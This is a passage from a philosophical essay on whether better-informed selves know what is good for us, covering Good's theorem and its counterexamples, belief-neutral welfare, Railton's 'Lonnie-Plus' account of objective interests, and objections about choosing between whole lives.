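Suppose Jill could let a later version of herself choose the drug, with the same utilities but with credences she reached by learning from evidence in this way. By her present utilities and credences, she should expect this to go at least as well as choosing now. Her reason to defer to her better-informed self therefore comes from her own utilities and credences, not from an outsider's view of what she should want.

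The theorem holds even if her present credences are unreasonable. The rescuer who trusts his dream gives blocking shaft A an expected utility of 9.5, so he should also expect to gain from finding out where the miners are, though only 0.5. But he expects to learn that they are in A, and if he were certain of it, he would expect to gain nothing by looking. The theorem also doesn't give him a reason to defer to everyone who knows more than he does. If he thinks an adviser wants the miners to drown, he may take her advice to block B as evidence that they are in A.

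### Where Good's theorem fails

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false". Since the proof is valid, any counterexample has to break one of its assumptions. The simplest assumption is that looking does no harm in itself. If the rescuers spent so long searching that two miners drowned first, they could save only eight, fewer than the nine they are sure to save now. Fred wanted to guess which box held the diamond, so knowing the answer would spoil the game for him.

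Evidence can also mislead even when all the assumptions hold. Suppose the rescuers can listen for tapping that seems to come from one of the shafts. If it comes from the right shaft 80% of the time, following it has an expected utility of only 8, so they should ignore it, and listening is worth nothing. If it is right 95% of the time, they should follow it, and V(look) rises to 9.5. But one time in twenty they will block the wrong shaft and all ten miners will drown, when ignorant rescuers would have saved nine. The theorem still holds, because it concerns what the rescuers can expect before they listen, but a better-informed self can choose worse than an ignorant one.

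Some agents reject the assumption that they should maximise expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a rule that allows a person to give extra weight to worse outcomes. She starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the value of each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of the improvement's value.

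Suppose a rescuer follows this rule and can listen for free. Half the time he will hear nothing, and will learn nothing from the silence. Otherwise he will hear tapping, which is right 95% of the time. If he hears it, blocking that shaft will be worth 0.95² × 10 = 9.03 to him, slightly more than the 9 for blocking neither, so he will do it. Before he listens, then, he has a 0.475 probability of saving ten miners, a 0.5 probability of saving nine and a 0.025 probability of saving none. By his rule, listening is worth

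0.975² × 9 + 0.475² × 1 = 8.78

which is less than 9, so he should refuse to listen. By ordinary expected utility, listening would be worth 9.25. The rescuer doesn't trust his better-informed self, because that self will take a risk that he would not accept in advance. This problem does not arise if he can learn for certain where the miners are, because he would then save all ten in either case. An agent with Buchak's preferences can therefore trust a *fully* informed self in such a case, but not always one who merely knows more.

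Ahmed and Salow's counterexample concerns inexact observation. A clock has an unmarked face and a single hand with 60 possible positions. If you glance at it, you can tell where the hand is to within one position. For 60 cents, you can buy a bet that pays a dollar if the hand is at an odd number, or a similar bet on even numbers. Without looking, you would buy neither. If you look when the hand is at 53, you can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so your credence in "even" rises to about 0.67 and you buy the losing bet. If the hand is at an even number, your credence in "odd" rises in the same way. You can work this out beforehand, so you should not look.

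Good's theorem fails here because the results do not form a partition. If the hand is at 53, your evidence is compatible with the hand being at 52, where you would have had different evidence. So you can't tell exactly what your evidence is. Some philosophers deny that this can happen. Also, you would buy the right bet if your credence were concentrated on the middle position after you looked. Ahmed and Salow think it is enough that these issues are controversial, since the theorem was supposed to be obvious. They replace "look before you leap" with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question, and to look only when looking lets you do that.

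### When nobody knows whose beliefs are false

In the cases so far, someone knew the facts or could have found them out, but sometimes an evaluator knows only that people disagree. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) discusses a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about what was inside a pillow. Joe thought the probability that it had a natural filling was 0.9, and Bob thought it was 0.1. If the filling was natural, Bob would pay Joe $100, and otherwise Joe would pay Bob $100. They had to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner would pay $50 to replace it.

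The winner therefore gains $50 and the loser loses $100. Joe expects to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35, and so does Bob. But the $100 only passes from one to the other, so together they are certain to lose the $50 that it costs to replace the pillow. If p is the probability that the filling is natural, their expected gains are:

| Probability used | Joe | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe's (p = 0.9) | +$35 | −$85 | −$50 |
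| Even odds (p = 0.5) | −$25 | −$25 | −$50 |
| Bob's (p = 0.1) | −$85 | +$35 | −$50 |

Economists usually count a change as an improvement if everyone prefers it. By this rule, called the Pareto principle, the bet is an improvement. But Joe and Bob agree to it only because they disagree about the pillow. Joe wants the filling to be natural and thinks it is, while Bob wants it to be artificial and thinks it is. Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement, in which opposed wishes and opposed beliefs lead to the same choice, "spurious unanimity". If Joe and Bob assigned the same probability p to the filling being natural, at most one of them would want to bet, since Joe expects to gain only if p is above 2/3 and Bob only if it is below 1/3.

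Brunnermeier and colleagues propose a "belief-neutral" criterion for such cases. The evaluator considers a set of reasonable beliefs, which includes each person's beliefs and every weighted average of them, and calculates everyone's expected utility using one of these beliefs at a time. A choice is worse by this criterion if it produces less total welfare than the alternative under every belief in the set. If Joe and Bob care equally about each dollar, and their welfare counts equally, the bet is worse than not betting, whoever is right about the pillow.

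A second version of the criterion does not require adding up their welfare. By Joe's beliefs, the bet will cost Bob $85 and gain Joe $35 on average. If Bob simply gave Joe $80 and they left the pillow alone, both would be better off than with the bet. For any other belief in the set, a similar payment would also leave both better off, although its size and direction depend on the belief.

The criterion applies only if the evaluator is sure that somebody's beliefs are distorted. If Joe and Bob would pay $50 for the fun of cutting open a pillow, their agreement is not spurious. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest asking them whether they would, and also set aside disagreements that arise because people rationally started from different credences.

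Sometimes the criterion gives no answer. In another version of the example, Bob is 90% confident that the pillow is poisonous, and removing a poisonous pillow would be worth $100 to society. By Bob's beliefs, cutting it open has an expected total value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = $85, but by Joe's it is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −$35, so the evaluator would need to know more about the pillow. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) studies the related question of which beliefs a planner should select when she worries that everyone's beliefs may be distorted.

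The criterion applies to the bet as a whole and doesn't identify what either man objectively prefers. By the outcome standard, only the man who will win objectively prefers to bet. The evaluator can know this without knowing who will win, and can still conclude that the bet is a bad way for the two of them to spend $50.

Facts that people agree on can make the criterion more useful. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe motorists who all know the average accident rate but each believe that accidents happen to other people. They see why the average driver should wear a seat belt but do not bother to wear one themselves. If the evaluator considers only beliefs that fit the average rate, she may be able to show that a seat-belt law would help, without knowing which drivers will crash.

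If the motorists all underestimated the average rate too, an evaluator could not detect the mistake from any weighted average of their beliefs. She could use a wider set of beliefs, as Brunnermeier and colleagues allow, but she would need some other reason for choosing it. The same problem arises when there is only one person. For the man with the petrol, the set of reasonable beliefs contains only his own, and according to those he should drink it.

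## A dehydrated traveller who wants milk: what a fully informed self would advise

Mistakes about one's own body can be harder to notice than the petrol mistake, which one sniff would have corrected. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels miserable in a foreign country. He wants to settle his stomach and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. He is homesick but also dehydrated, which travellers often cannot tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest, so it would make both his stomach and the dehydration worse. Drinking plenty of clear liquids would soon help, even with the homesickness, but he doesn't like the idea.

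We could treat Lonnie like the man with the petrol, keeping his utilities and correcting his credences. Suppose recovering is worth 10 to him, the taste of milk adds 2 and the taste of water subtracts 1. If he gives milk a 0.7 chance of curing him and water a 0.3 chance, milk has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 2 = 9, and water has one of 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. In fact only water will cure him, so milk is worth 2 and water is worth 9. Railton also concludes that Lonnie should have the water, but he asks what a better-informed Lonnie would want, and a better-informed Lonnie might have different utilities.

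### From what Lonnie wants to what is good for him

Railton begins with a person's subjective interests, which are the person's wants, conscious or not. He compares them to tastes. Sugar is sweet to us because of facts about sugar, our tongues and the circumstances in which we eat it. Similarly, facts about Lonnie, milk and his surroundings explain why he finds milk attractive. Railton calls these facts the "reduction basis" of the want. They are objective, but they do not show that milk is good for Lonnie, because his ignorance is part of the reason he wants it.

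Lonnie-Plus is an imagined version of Lonnie with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete and vivid knowledge of his own body, mind, history and circumstances, and no faults in his reasoning about means and ends. We ask what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if he were in Lonnie's condition and circumstances, not what he wants for himself. Lonnie-Plus knows about the dehydration and how unpleasant Lonnie would find the water. He would want himself, in Lonnie's place, to want clear liquids, or at least to act as if he did.

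Clear liquids are therefore an objective interest of Lonnie's. For Railton, something is non-morally good for a person if it would satisfy one of their objective interests. Because of how they are made, some people may need rather unappealing things to flourish, and Railton would rather call those things cruel or philistine than deny that they could be good for anyone.

Water is good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the available drinks, not because Lonnie-Plus recommends it. Those facts form the reduction basis of his objective interest. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. If a sample of uranium has an objective chance of one fifth of decaying at a certain rate, an ideally informed physicist will have a credence of one fifth that it will. The chance explains the credence, not the other way round. Similarly, Lonnie-Plus recommends water because it is in Lonnie's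 interest.

If that is so, we might wonder why we need Lonnie-Plus. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a post on a philosophy blog, suggests saying instead that a person's objective interest is whatever would in fact best fulfil his ultimate desires, as in the calculation above. When the post's author put this to Railton, he replied, roughly, that learning so much might change what a person ultimately wants. The author objected that if, through some quirk of human psychology, learning every fact about snails would make us want to count blades of grass, that would hardly show that counting grass was good for us now.

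One commenter replied that Railton could accept this conclusion, since we have little reason to think that our psychology is so strange. The commenter added that a fully informed person would know how he had acquired the desire and would probably want to resist it. This reply is sensible for the snail and grass examples, but it uses the person's other desires to decide which new ones he should keep. That is close to fulfilling the desires he started with.

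### How Lonnie learns to like 7-Up

Railton wants objective interests to explain things, so he requires facts about them to meet two conditions. The first is independence, meaning that the facts must hold whether or not anyone believes them, or even has good reason to. Lonnie's need for water meets this condition, since he would be dehydrated whatever he thought was wrong with him. The second is feedback, meaning that we can interact with these facts and that doing so shapes what we perceive, think and do.

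Railton continues the story to show that interests can pass the test of feedback. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels much worse. Still craving something familiar, he sees a sign for 7-Up, buys a bottle and enjoys it. He drinks several more that evening because the taste comforts him, and the next morning he feels much better. The next time he is ill abroad, he looks for 7-Up or something like it. After enough trips, he wants clear liquids when he feels this way and is put off by milk, though he may never find out why.

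Railton calls this the wants/interests mechanism. People try things and tend to keep the wants that lead to satisfactory results. He argues that something like it must exist, because creatures whose wants never adjusted to their needs would not have lasted long. The mechanism can also work for interests that are not needs. For example, a student who thinks he is suited to mathematics may take courses in both mathematics and philosophy and find that philosophy suits him better.

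Railton also imagines Tad, who is in the same state as Lonnie but wants clear liquids and drinks them. Tad perks up while Lonnie stays listless. Both drink what they want, so the difference is that Tad's wants fit his interests. Tad's belief that they fit can't explain the difference, because Lonnie might have been just as confident about the milk.

A sceptic could say that the water explains Tad's recovery and that talk of interests adds nothing. Railton answers that chemists still use valence to explain how atoms combine, although physics explains valence. His answer seems fair, because the concept of an interest covers cases that have little physiology in common, such as the traveller's drink and the student's choice of subject.

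However, the mechanism responds to how people feel, and Railton admits that it is less reliable when an interest is less directly connected to those feelings. For example, people keep eating more sugar even in societies that know it is a health hazard. The mechanism would also work against some interests. If the fully informed Lonnie-Plus wanted Lonnie to finish a gruelling pilgrimage, Lonnie would learn from each day's walking to want to stop. So the mechanism is good evidence that people can learn what will make them feel well, but weaker evidence that they can learn what their fully informed selves would want for them, except where those are the same.

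### Sidgwick, Brandt, Lewis and Smith

Before Railton, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered a similar definition in *The Methods of Ethics*. On this view, a man's future good on the whole is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him and fully realised them in imagination. If Lonnie foresaw a night of cramps after the milk and a good morning after the water, he would want the water. Railton's definition differs in referring to what the well-informed man would want for his less informed self, rather than what he would himself desire.

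In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposes a more psychological test, which he calls cognitive psychotherapy, though it involves no therapist. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time, without rewards, evaluative language or the influence of someone he admires. A desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise.

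Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, points out that Brandt has two standards for actions. An act is rational "to a first approximation" if the agent would do it with his present desires and the best possible beliefs. It is fully rational if his desires would also have survived cognitive psychotherapy. Lonnie's choice of milk fails the first standard, because he wants to feel better and the milk won't help. But Brandt requires only available information. If Lonnie had fallen ill before anyone understood dehydration, his choice might have met that standard, though water would still have been good for him on Railton's definition.

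Brandt's higher standard gives odd results for the part of Lonnie's craving that is simply a love of milk. According to Sennett, Brandt accepts that people acquire some desires so early and so firmly that no information would remove them, and he counts these desires as rational. Sennett objects that an alcoholic's desire to drink could then be rational. The standard would also make Lonnie's desire for milk irrational, even when he was healthy and at home, if vividly imagining how a dairy works would put him off milk for good. Hubin makes this point about a diner who would lose his appetite for tripe if he thought hard enough about where it comes from. That seems to reflect the diner's squeamishness and give him no reason to order something else.

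Hubin would instead correct an agent's beliefs and leave his basic desires alone, as we did with the man with the petrol. He would judge an act by whether it serves those desires, even if the agent would lose them once fully informed. Railton can mostly agree, because Lonnie-Plus might find milk disgusting after all he has learned about it and still want a healthy Lonnie to enjoy a glass.

*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999) gives a theory of values in general, starting from the rough idea that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. On this account, to value something is to want to want it, and the ideal condition is to be as fully acquainted with it as imagination allows. This fits people who are at odds with their own cravings, since Lonnie could crave milk while wishing that he didn't. But imagining something fully is different from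 knowing what it causes. Lonnie could imagine the taste and feel of milk perfectly and still know nothing about dehydration. Lewis's condition therefore seems better for finding out whether Lonnie values being well than for finding out what he should drink. And if "we" means people in general, then knowing what we would value may not help much in understanding one man's taste for milk.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith added two conditions to the accurate information and vivid imagination that Williams asks for, as he recalls in *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024). The agent's desires for ends had to be general, coherent and unified, and everyone who met all these conditions had to end up with the same desires for ends. Otherwise, Smith thought, it would be arbitrary which desires people were left with, and arbitrary desires could not justify anything.

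This last requirement, convergence, makes no difference if Lonnie wants to recover, since every ideal agent could want people to get what they want in such cases. But suppose Lonnie knew everything and still cared more about the taste of home than about avoiding a night of cramps. The milk would then be good for him by Railton's definition, but it would be desirable by Smith's 1994 definition only if all ideal agents would want the same for someone with Lonnie's tastes.

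Smith now thinks that his argument for convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who consider each other's arguments and make their own views as coherent as they can. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who bases morality on a kind of agreement. We could not say which of them had reasoned ideally without already knowing what is desirable, and we were supposed to learn that from what ideal reasoners agree on. Smith still argues for convergence on two desires: that everyone be helped to keep the abilities they need as agents, and that one not interfere with anyone's use of them. He treats non-moral reasons as dependent on what a person happens to want, so his view of Lonnie's drink is now much closer to Railton's.

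### Why the ideal self should give advice

All these definitions compare a person with an improved version of himself, who may not need the same things. Suppose that Lonnie is also lost and his hotel sells a guidebook. The guidebook would be good for him, but Lonnie-Plus knows every street in the city and doesn't need one. If what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want for himself, the definition wrongly implies that the guidebook is not good for Lonnie.

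This is an example of the conditional fallacy, a name Egonsson (2006) credits to Robert Shope. The fallacy is to define a fact about someone by what would be true under a certain condition, when that condition would itself change the fact. Lonnie needs a guidebook because he doesn't know the city, but a fully informed Lonnie would know it and wouldn't need one.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how philosophers arrived at Railton's answer. In a slightly shortened form, the steps are:

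1. Something is good for me if and only if I desire it.
2. It is good for me if and only if I would desire it with full information about it and its implications.
3. It is good for me if and only if I would desire it if I had full information about all the lives open to me, could understand that information, had experienced those lives and reasoned well about means.
4. It is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it.

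*Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) describes a theory close to the simple one in step 1, on which it is good for us to get what we want. The simple theory fails because a person may want a drug without knowing its long-term effects. Step 2 solves that problem, and step 3 deals with people who have the information but can't take it in. But step 3 implies that a labourer with no education would benefit from working on hard mathematical problems if his ideal self had come to enjoy them. Step 4 avoids this implication because the ideal self can see that the labourer would not enjoy them.

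Smith (2004), in *Ethics and the A Priori*, calls the last approach the advice model. He contrasts it with the example model, on which we have reason to do what our ideal selves would do in their own ideal circumstances. Smith later gives a case in which following the example would be a mistake. A man cares only about getting as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. An apple would give him more pleasure in the long run than a chocolate, so his ideal self eats the apple. But the real man finds the chocolate so tempting that he can resist it only by causing himself pain. If the apple is better by 5 units and the pain of resisting takes away 8 units, his ideal self would advise him to eat the chocolate.

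Advice also explains why Lonnie should have the guidebook. Railton notes that Lonnie-Plus presumably wants no more information, because he already has it all, but might want himself to want it if he were in Lonnie's place.

Even so, *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* gives an example to show that the fallacy can return. Suppose that Lonnie's strongest desire is to die if he ever becomes less intelligent than he was, as some people would rather die than get dementia. Nothing in the idealisation removes this desire, so Lonnie-Plus has it too. When we ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want if he found himself in Lonnie's condition, he would want to die, because he would have lost an enormous amount of intelligence. But Lonnie has not lost any intelligence, and dying would plainly not be good for him.

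The post offers two solutions and credits them at least partly to the philosopher Liz Harman. We could fix what the desire refers to before we idealise Lonnie, so that Lonnie-Plus wants never to be less intelligent than the actual Lonnie. Or we could ask Lonnie-Plus to suppose that he is, and always has been, in Lonnie's condition, and then ask what he wants. A commenter doubted that this second request made sense, because Lonnie-Plus would have to set aside the knowledge that makes his advice worth having. The author replied that Lonnie-Plus can use the facts without supposing that he knows them. For example, he could reason that the guidebook has a good map and that, supposing he has never been to this city, he should buy it.

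I think both solutions deal with the desire to die, but neither guarantees that Lonnie-Plus will be a good adviser. Shemmer asks what standards Lonnie-Plus should use. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, that reflects John's goals, not what is good for the neighbour. Lonnie-Plus may also have different goals from Lonnie, so he might want things for Lonnie that suit only himself. Stipulating that he is benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what we are trying to define.

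Shemmer instead requires that the advice be reasonable, and that someone Lonnie has good reason to trust could at least in principle see why he should accept it. This rules out some advice. For example, if a person's ideal self converted to a religion when the evidence allowed but did not require it, it would be unreasonable for the real person to convert just because his ideal self wanted him to. But Shemmer argues that the only coherent version of Railton's view then conflicts with our ordinary idea of what is good for people.

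Railton's exact wording lets him answer the point about benevolence. Lonnie-Plus is to say what he would want if *he* were the one with the upset stomach, so he needs only ordinary concern for himself, not benevolence towards a neighbour. But his concern for himself may have changed along with everything else, which is why the desire to die was a problem.

Railton partly concedes this. He says that it may be psychologically impossible for Lonnie-Plus to set aside all his present desires, and he compares this to a measuring instrument that disturbs what it measures. He points out that even asking people about their ordinary preferences can change those preferences, and we do not conclude that people have none. But when a thermometer warms the water slightly, we know what it would mean for the reading to be wrong. To say that Lonnie-Plus is wrong about Lonnie's interests, we need some idea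 of those interests that does not come from Lonnie-Plus. We have one in the case of the drink, because Lonnie wants to feel better and water will help him do so. If he had no such desire, it would be much harder to tell good advice from bad.

### David and the music festival

In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) raises this difficulty for things that are good in themselves. Railton calls an interest intrinsic if it does not depend on any other objective interest. Water is good for Lonnie because it restores his health, so his intrinsic interest is health. Zhuang's example is David, who, like Lonnie, is miserable in a foreign country. David thinks of turning on the radio, which has only boring news, and does not know about a music festival near his apartment. If listening to music is intrinsically good for David, his ideal self, David-Plus,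 would want him to want to go to the festival. Zhuang asks how anyone could tell this from the natural facts and argues that Railton has three possible answers, all bad.

One answer is that only David-Plus knows what he would advise. What is good for David then depends on personal desires that the theory does not explain. Zhuang argues that this makes the account circular, because what is good for David comes down to what David thinks is good for him.

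Another answer is that we can tell from David's present state, because he is already a fan of music. But Zhuang objects that David's good would then depend on his state of mind, which would violate independence. This answer would also leave out people who have never heard music but would love it if they did.

The remaining answer is that David would *become* a fan if he were fully informed. Zhuang replies that the actual David may feel nothing for music, so it is hard to see why David-Plus's tastes should give him a reason to go.

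The charge of circularity seems weak to me. Lonnie was dehydrated even though nobody knew it. Zhuang anticipates this reply and says that the real problem is the unexplained desires. But a definition that mentions desires is circular only if we have to explain those desires in terms of what is good for the person. Railton explains them by their reduction basis, just as he explains the taste of sugar, and we can define sweetness by how people react to sugar without circularity.

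The objection about independence also seems to misread Railton. He requires David's interests to be independent of what anyone *thinks* they are, but not of David's psychology. He explicitly includes Lonnie's existing tastes, and his ability to acquire new ones, in the reduction basis. As he says, a person's weight is an objective fact about him even though it depends partly on his past choices. Someone who has never heard music may already be disposed to love it, and that disposition could be part of the reduction basis too.

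Zhuang's third objection is the strongest. Railton can answer part of it, because David-Plus is advising the actual David and knows how he would react. If David would be bored all evening, David-Plus has no obvious reason to send him. If he would be captivated after two songs, it seems right to say that the festival would be good for him, even though he feels nothing for music now. And if David-Plus loves music only because his enhanced mind can follow every detail of a fugue, he should keep that pleasure to himself. Shemmer makes a similar point about an ideal self who has learned to appreciate fine wine and would not recommend it to someone who can't taste the difference. (Shemmer adds that we can't define a person's good by what he would enjoy without using the notions we set out to explain. Railton could reply that David's enjoyment is just one of the facts that David-Plus considers.)

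It is harder to say what would make the advice matter to David if he had no interest in acquiring a new taste. Railton claims only that if we wonder whether something we want is really good for us, and then learn that we would not want ourselves to want it if we were fully informed, most of us would count that against pursuing it. He admits that neither reason nor logic may require this, and that it may be "merely psychological". Zhuang wants natural facts to have more authority over David than that, and Railton's theory may be unable to provide it. Ariela Tubert is more confident in advice, arguing in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* that the advice model is so closely tied to the actual agent's psychology that the reasons it supplies must be connected with that agent's motivation.

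Lonnie and David differ in what they already wanted, which matters when we ask what an agent really *prefers*. Lonnie already wanted to feel better, so we can say that he really wanted the water. The festival might well be good for David, but if he has never cared about music or about discovering new pleasures, it would be odd to say that he really wanted to go. Suppose also that he could come to love music only after two years of lessons. Before recommending them, David-Plus would have to compare David's life with music and his life without it, and David might judge each life differently depending on which one he had lived.

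## A choice between whole lives: whether full information is possible or needed

Ruth is twenty-two and must choose between two offers. Her uncle wants her to take over his sheep farm, in a valley with eleven inhabitants, and a newspaper has offered to train her as a foreign correspondent. Either would probably take up most of her life. She suspects that after thirty years on the farm she would love the quiet and find journalists shallow, but that after thirty years as a journalist she would find even a week in the valley unbearable.

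On a full-information account, the better life for Ruth is the one she would want for herself if she knew all about both. The account was easy to apply to Lonnie, the traveller who craved milk, because a doctor could have told him the fact he was missing in one sentence. It is less clear that Ruth could ever learn everything she is missing, or that she would still be a suitable judge if she did.

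### Living both lives

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the full-information approach is "unworkable". Applied to Ruth, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. How good a life would be for Ruth depends on how she would rank it if she knew accurately what each of her possible lives was like.
2. She can learn some of what a life is like only by experiencing it, so no report would be enough.
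3. She would therefore have to live each life, either remembering the earlier ones or forgetting them.
4. If she remembers them, she does not experience the later lives as someone who had lived only those lives would.
5. If she forgets them, she experiences each life accurately, but she forms a separate view of her options in each one, and these views may conflict.
6. The account gives us no way to choose between the conflicting views, so it does not give us a ranking.

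The second premise is plausible. Ruth's uncle could tell her that she will sleep four hours a night during lambing, and she could believe him without knowing what the twentieth such night is like for someone who has come to care about the sheep.

The fourth premise is plausible too. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) recalls his example of first kisses, in which someone who has already kissed many people cannot find out what a given kiss would have been like as her first. In *Phenomenal Well-Being*, Campbell (2006) points out that if all of a person's possible lives include 1963, the news of President Kennedy's assassination will have its real effect only in the life he tries first. Similarly, if Ruth tried journalism first, she would arrive on the farm knowing exactly what she had given up, something her uncle has never known.

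We could avoid this by making her forget each life before she starts the next, then returning all her memories at the end. It is simpler to imagine two copies of Ruth, one sent to the farm and the other to the newspaper, who meet thirty years later. Each knows her own life perfectly and may sincerely recommend it to the young Ruth. If we gave one person both sets of memories, she would be a third Ruth with a third opinion, which might depend on which memories came back last.

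A person can also reach conflicting verdicts about a single life. Campbell describes Jackie, who thinks her life could not be going better and does not know that her husband has been having an affair with her sister for years. She sees a film about a woman in the same position and judges that the woman's life is pitiable. When she later discovers the affair, she may decide that her own life isn't pitiable, because she still has her friends and her work. Perhaps she was too hard on the woman in the film, or perhaps she is now protecting herself, and we could not determine which by learning more facts about the affair.

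### Rough rankings and incomparable lives

Campbell accepts the version with amnesia and tries to get a ranking from it by asking only how satisfying each life would feel from the inside, not which would be best overall. An idealised version of the person enters each possible life, as if in a dream that seems real while it lasts, and afterwards remembers how every moment felt at the time. This judge then compares the lives two at a time. The more satisfying life gets two points and the other gets none. If the judge can't confidently say which is more satisfying, they are "roughly equal" and get one point each.

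The method uses points because two lives can each be roughly equal to a third without being roughly equal to each other. Suppose Ruth could also become a vet. The judge finds the vet's life roughly equal to both the farm and journalism, but is sure that the farm is more satisfying than journalism. The farm then gets 3 points, the vet's life 2 and journalism 1. Campbell claims only that such a ranking will be accurate enough, not that it will be perfectly precise.

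This works only if there is already a fact about how satisfying each life is. Campbell says that if there isn't, he knows of no adequate solution to the problem of conflicting verdicts. To show that very different experiences belong on one scale, he compares playing catch with one's son to eating a good Thai meal. If we add a hair to the food, then a huffy waiter, then too much spice, at some point the game of catch will clearly be more satisfying. But this shows only that a bad enough meal is less satisfying than the game of catch, not that the good meal has an exact place on the same scale.

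The most satisfying life may not be the one the person would prefer, either. Campbell imagines that someone's most satisfying option is to become a serial killer, and hopes that most of us would not want such a life even if we knew it would satisfy us most. So his ranking would show what Ruth really prefers only if satisfaction were all she cared about.

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* suggests another way to deal with the two Ruths. On this view, what counts is how you feel about a life while you are leading it, and how you would have felt about it if you had never led it is irrelevant. Suppose the two Ruths rate the lives like this:

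| | The farm | Journalism |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth after thirty years of farming | 8 | 3 |
| Ruth after thirty years of journalism | 4 | 9 |

We would then ignore the 3 and the 4, and compare the farmer's 8 with the journalist's 9. Journalism seems to win, although the farmer would disagree. But we could double both the farmer's numbers without changing her preferences, and then the farm would win by 16 to 9. For this method to give an answer, we need a way to put the two women's preferences on one scale.

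We could also accept that neither life is better for Ruth. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and it would be surprising if "better for Ruth" had no borderline cases. One sign of this kind of incomparability is that a small improvement to one life does not make it better than the other. If the lives were exactly equal in value, another £500 a year from the newspaper ought to make that job the better choice, but the two Ruths would go on disagreeing. The account would still settle many other choices. If Ruth had a third offer, from a call centre where both of her older selves would have been miserable, they would agree that she should turn it down.

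This seems to be the best reply to Sobel's argument, at least if we want to know what someone really prefers. Ruth may have no preference between the two lives for better information to uncover. But if so, full information doesn't determine how good every possible life is, and the account gives no answer for the very decisions people most want help with.

### Would the adviser still be Ruth?

In 1995 the philosopher Connie Rosati raised two objections of a different kind, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article. One is that what is good for a person has to connect with what she cares about, and her fully informed adviser may care about other things. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. To understand what this is like for them, the adviser has to feel for them, and may then want her to stop. But if the woman has no empathy, the advice may not move her. Norlin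 compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to order the chocolate pie.

Zhuang's 2025 complaint about the music festival was similar, and part of the answer was that a sensible adviser considers how the real person would react. That answers the pie example, since the real woman would hate the pie. It is less helpful in the example of the friends, because the adviser may want the woman to stop for their sake, whether or not stopping would make her happier.

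Rosati also objects that the account identifies a person with her present motives, so it cannot properly deal with questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that we can treat a person's ideals as part of her motives. If the woman who criticises her friends wishes she were kinder, she already has a reason to listen to a kinder adviser. If she has no such wish, Beaulieu's reply doesn't apply to her, and it seems wrong to say she really wants to stop.

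Rosati's other main objection is that the adviser could not exist. Choosing liquorice ice cream over peach leaves your tastes as they were, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity means choosing which sensibilities to develop. A normal person has to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character so easily that she would have no character of her own, and so no basis for preferring one life to the other.

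Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. A good novelist can see the world as two very different characters see it and still know which of them she would rather be. But the novelist has her own life to judge from, while Ruth has hardly started the life that her adviser is supposed to judge from.

Norlin also points out that these objections apply only if the adviser knows *everything* about the options. We could ask instead what Ruth would want if she knew all she was capable of knowing. Rosati herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Ruth could work through one lambing season, spend a month in a newsroom and talk to people who have given up each kind of life, and she would still be recognisably Ruth.

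This more modest condition can leave important mistakes uncorrected. Suppose a water company secretly plans to flood the valley for a reservoir in five years. Ruth can't find this out, so she would still choose the farm even if she knew everything she could, and we would want to say that she was wrong about which offer she really preferred. We can avoid this problem by treating two kinds of information differently. The adviser can know every fact about what will happen in the valley, since knowing about a reservoir does not turn anyone into a different person, but she needs only a reasonable idea of what it is like to live there.

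### The same fact in different forms

Even modest information raises a problem that the philosopher J. David Velleman pointed out in a 1988 article about Brandt's version of the account. We can represent the same fact in many ways, and what we want may depend on which one we use. Ruth's uncle could tell her that one lamb in ten dies or that nine in ten live. She could read the figure in a table or see a photograph of a dead lamb. She might want the farm after one of these and not after another, although all of them are accurate.

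Brandt asks the person to bring the information to mind vividly, but the same facts can be pictured vividly in different ways. We can picture either one dead lamb or nine healthy ones. We could require Ruth to consider every way of representing the facts, but she would have to consider these in some order, and the order might also affect her.

A better solution may be to count only the preferences a person keeps under every accurate description of the facts. If Ruth wants the farm however her uncle describes the lambs, the problem does not arise. If her preference changes with the description, we can say that she has no settled preference about that aspect of farming. This leaves her with fewer real preferences than Brandt might have hoped, but we don't have to pick one description and call the result her rational desire.

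### Choosing an experience you have never had

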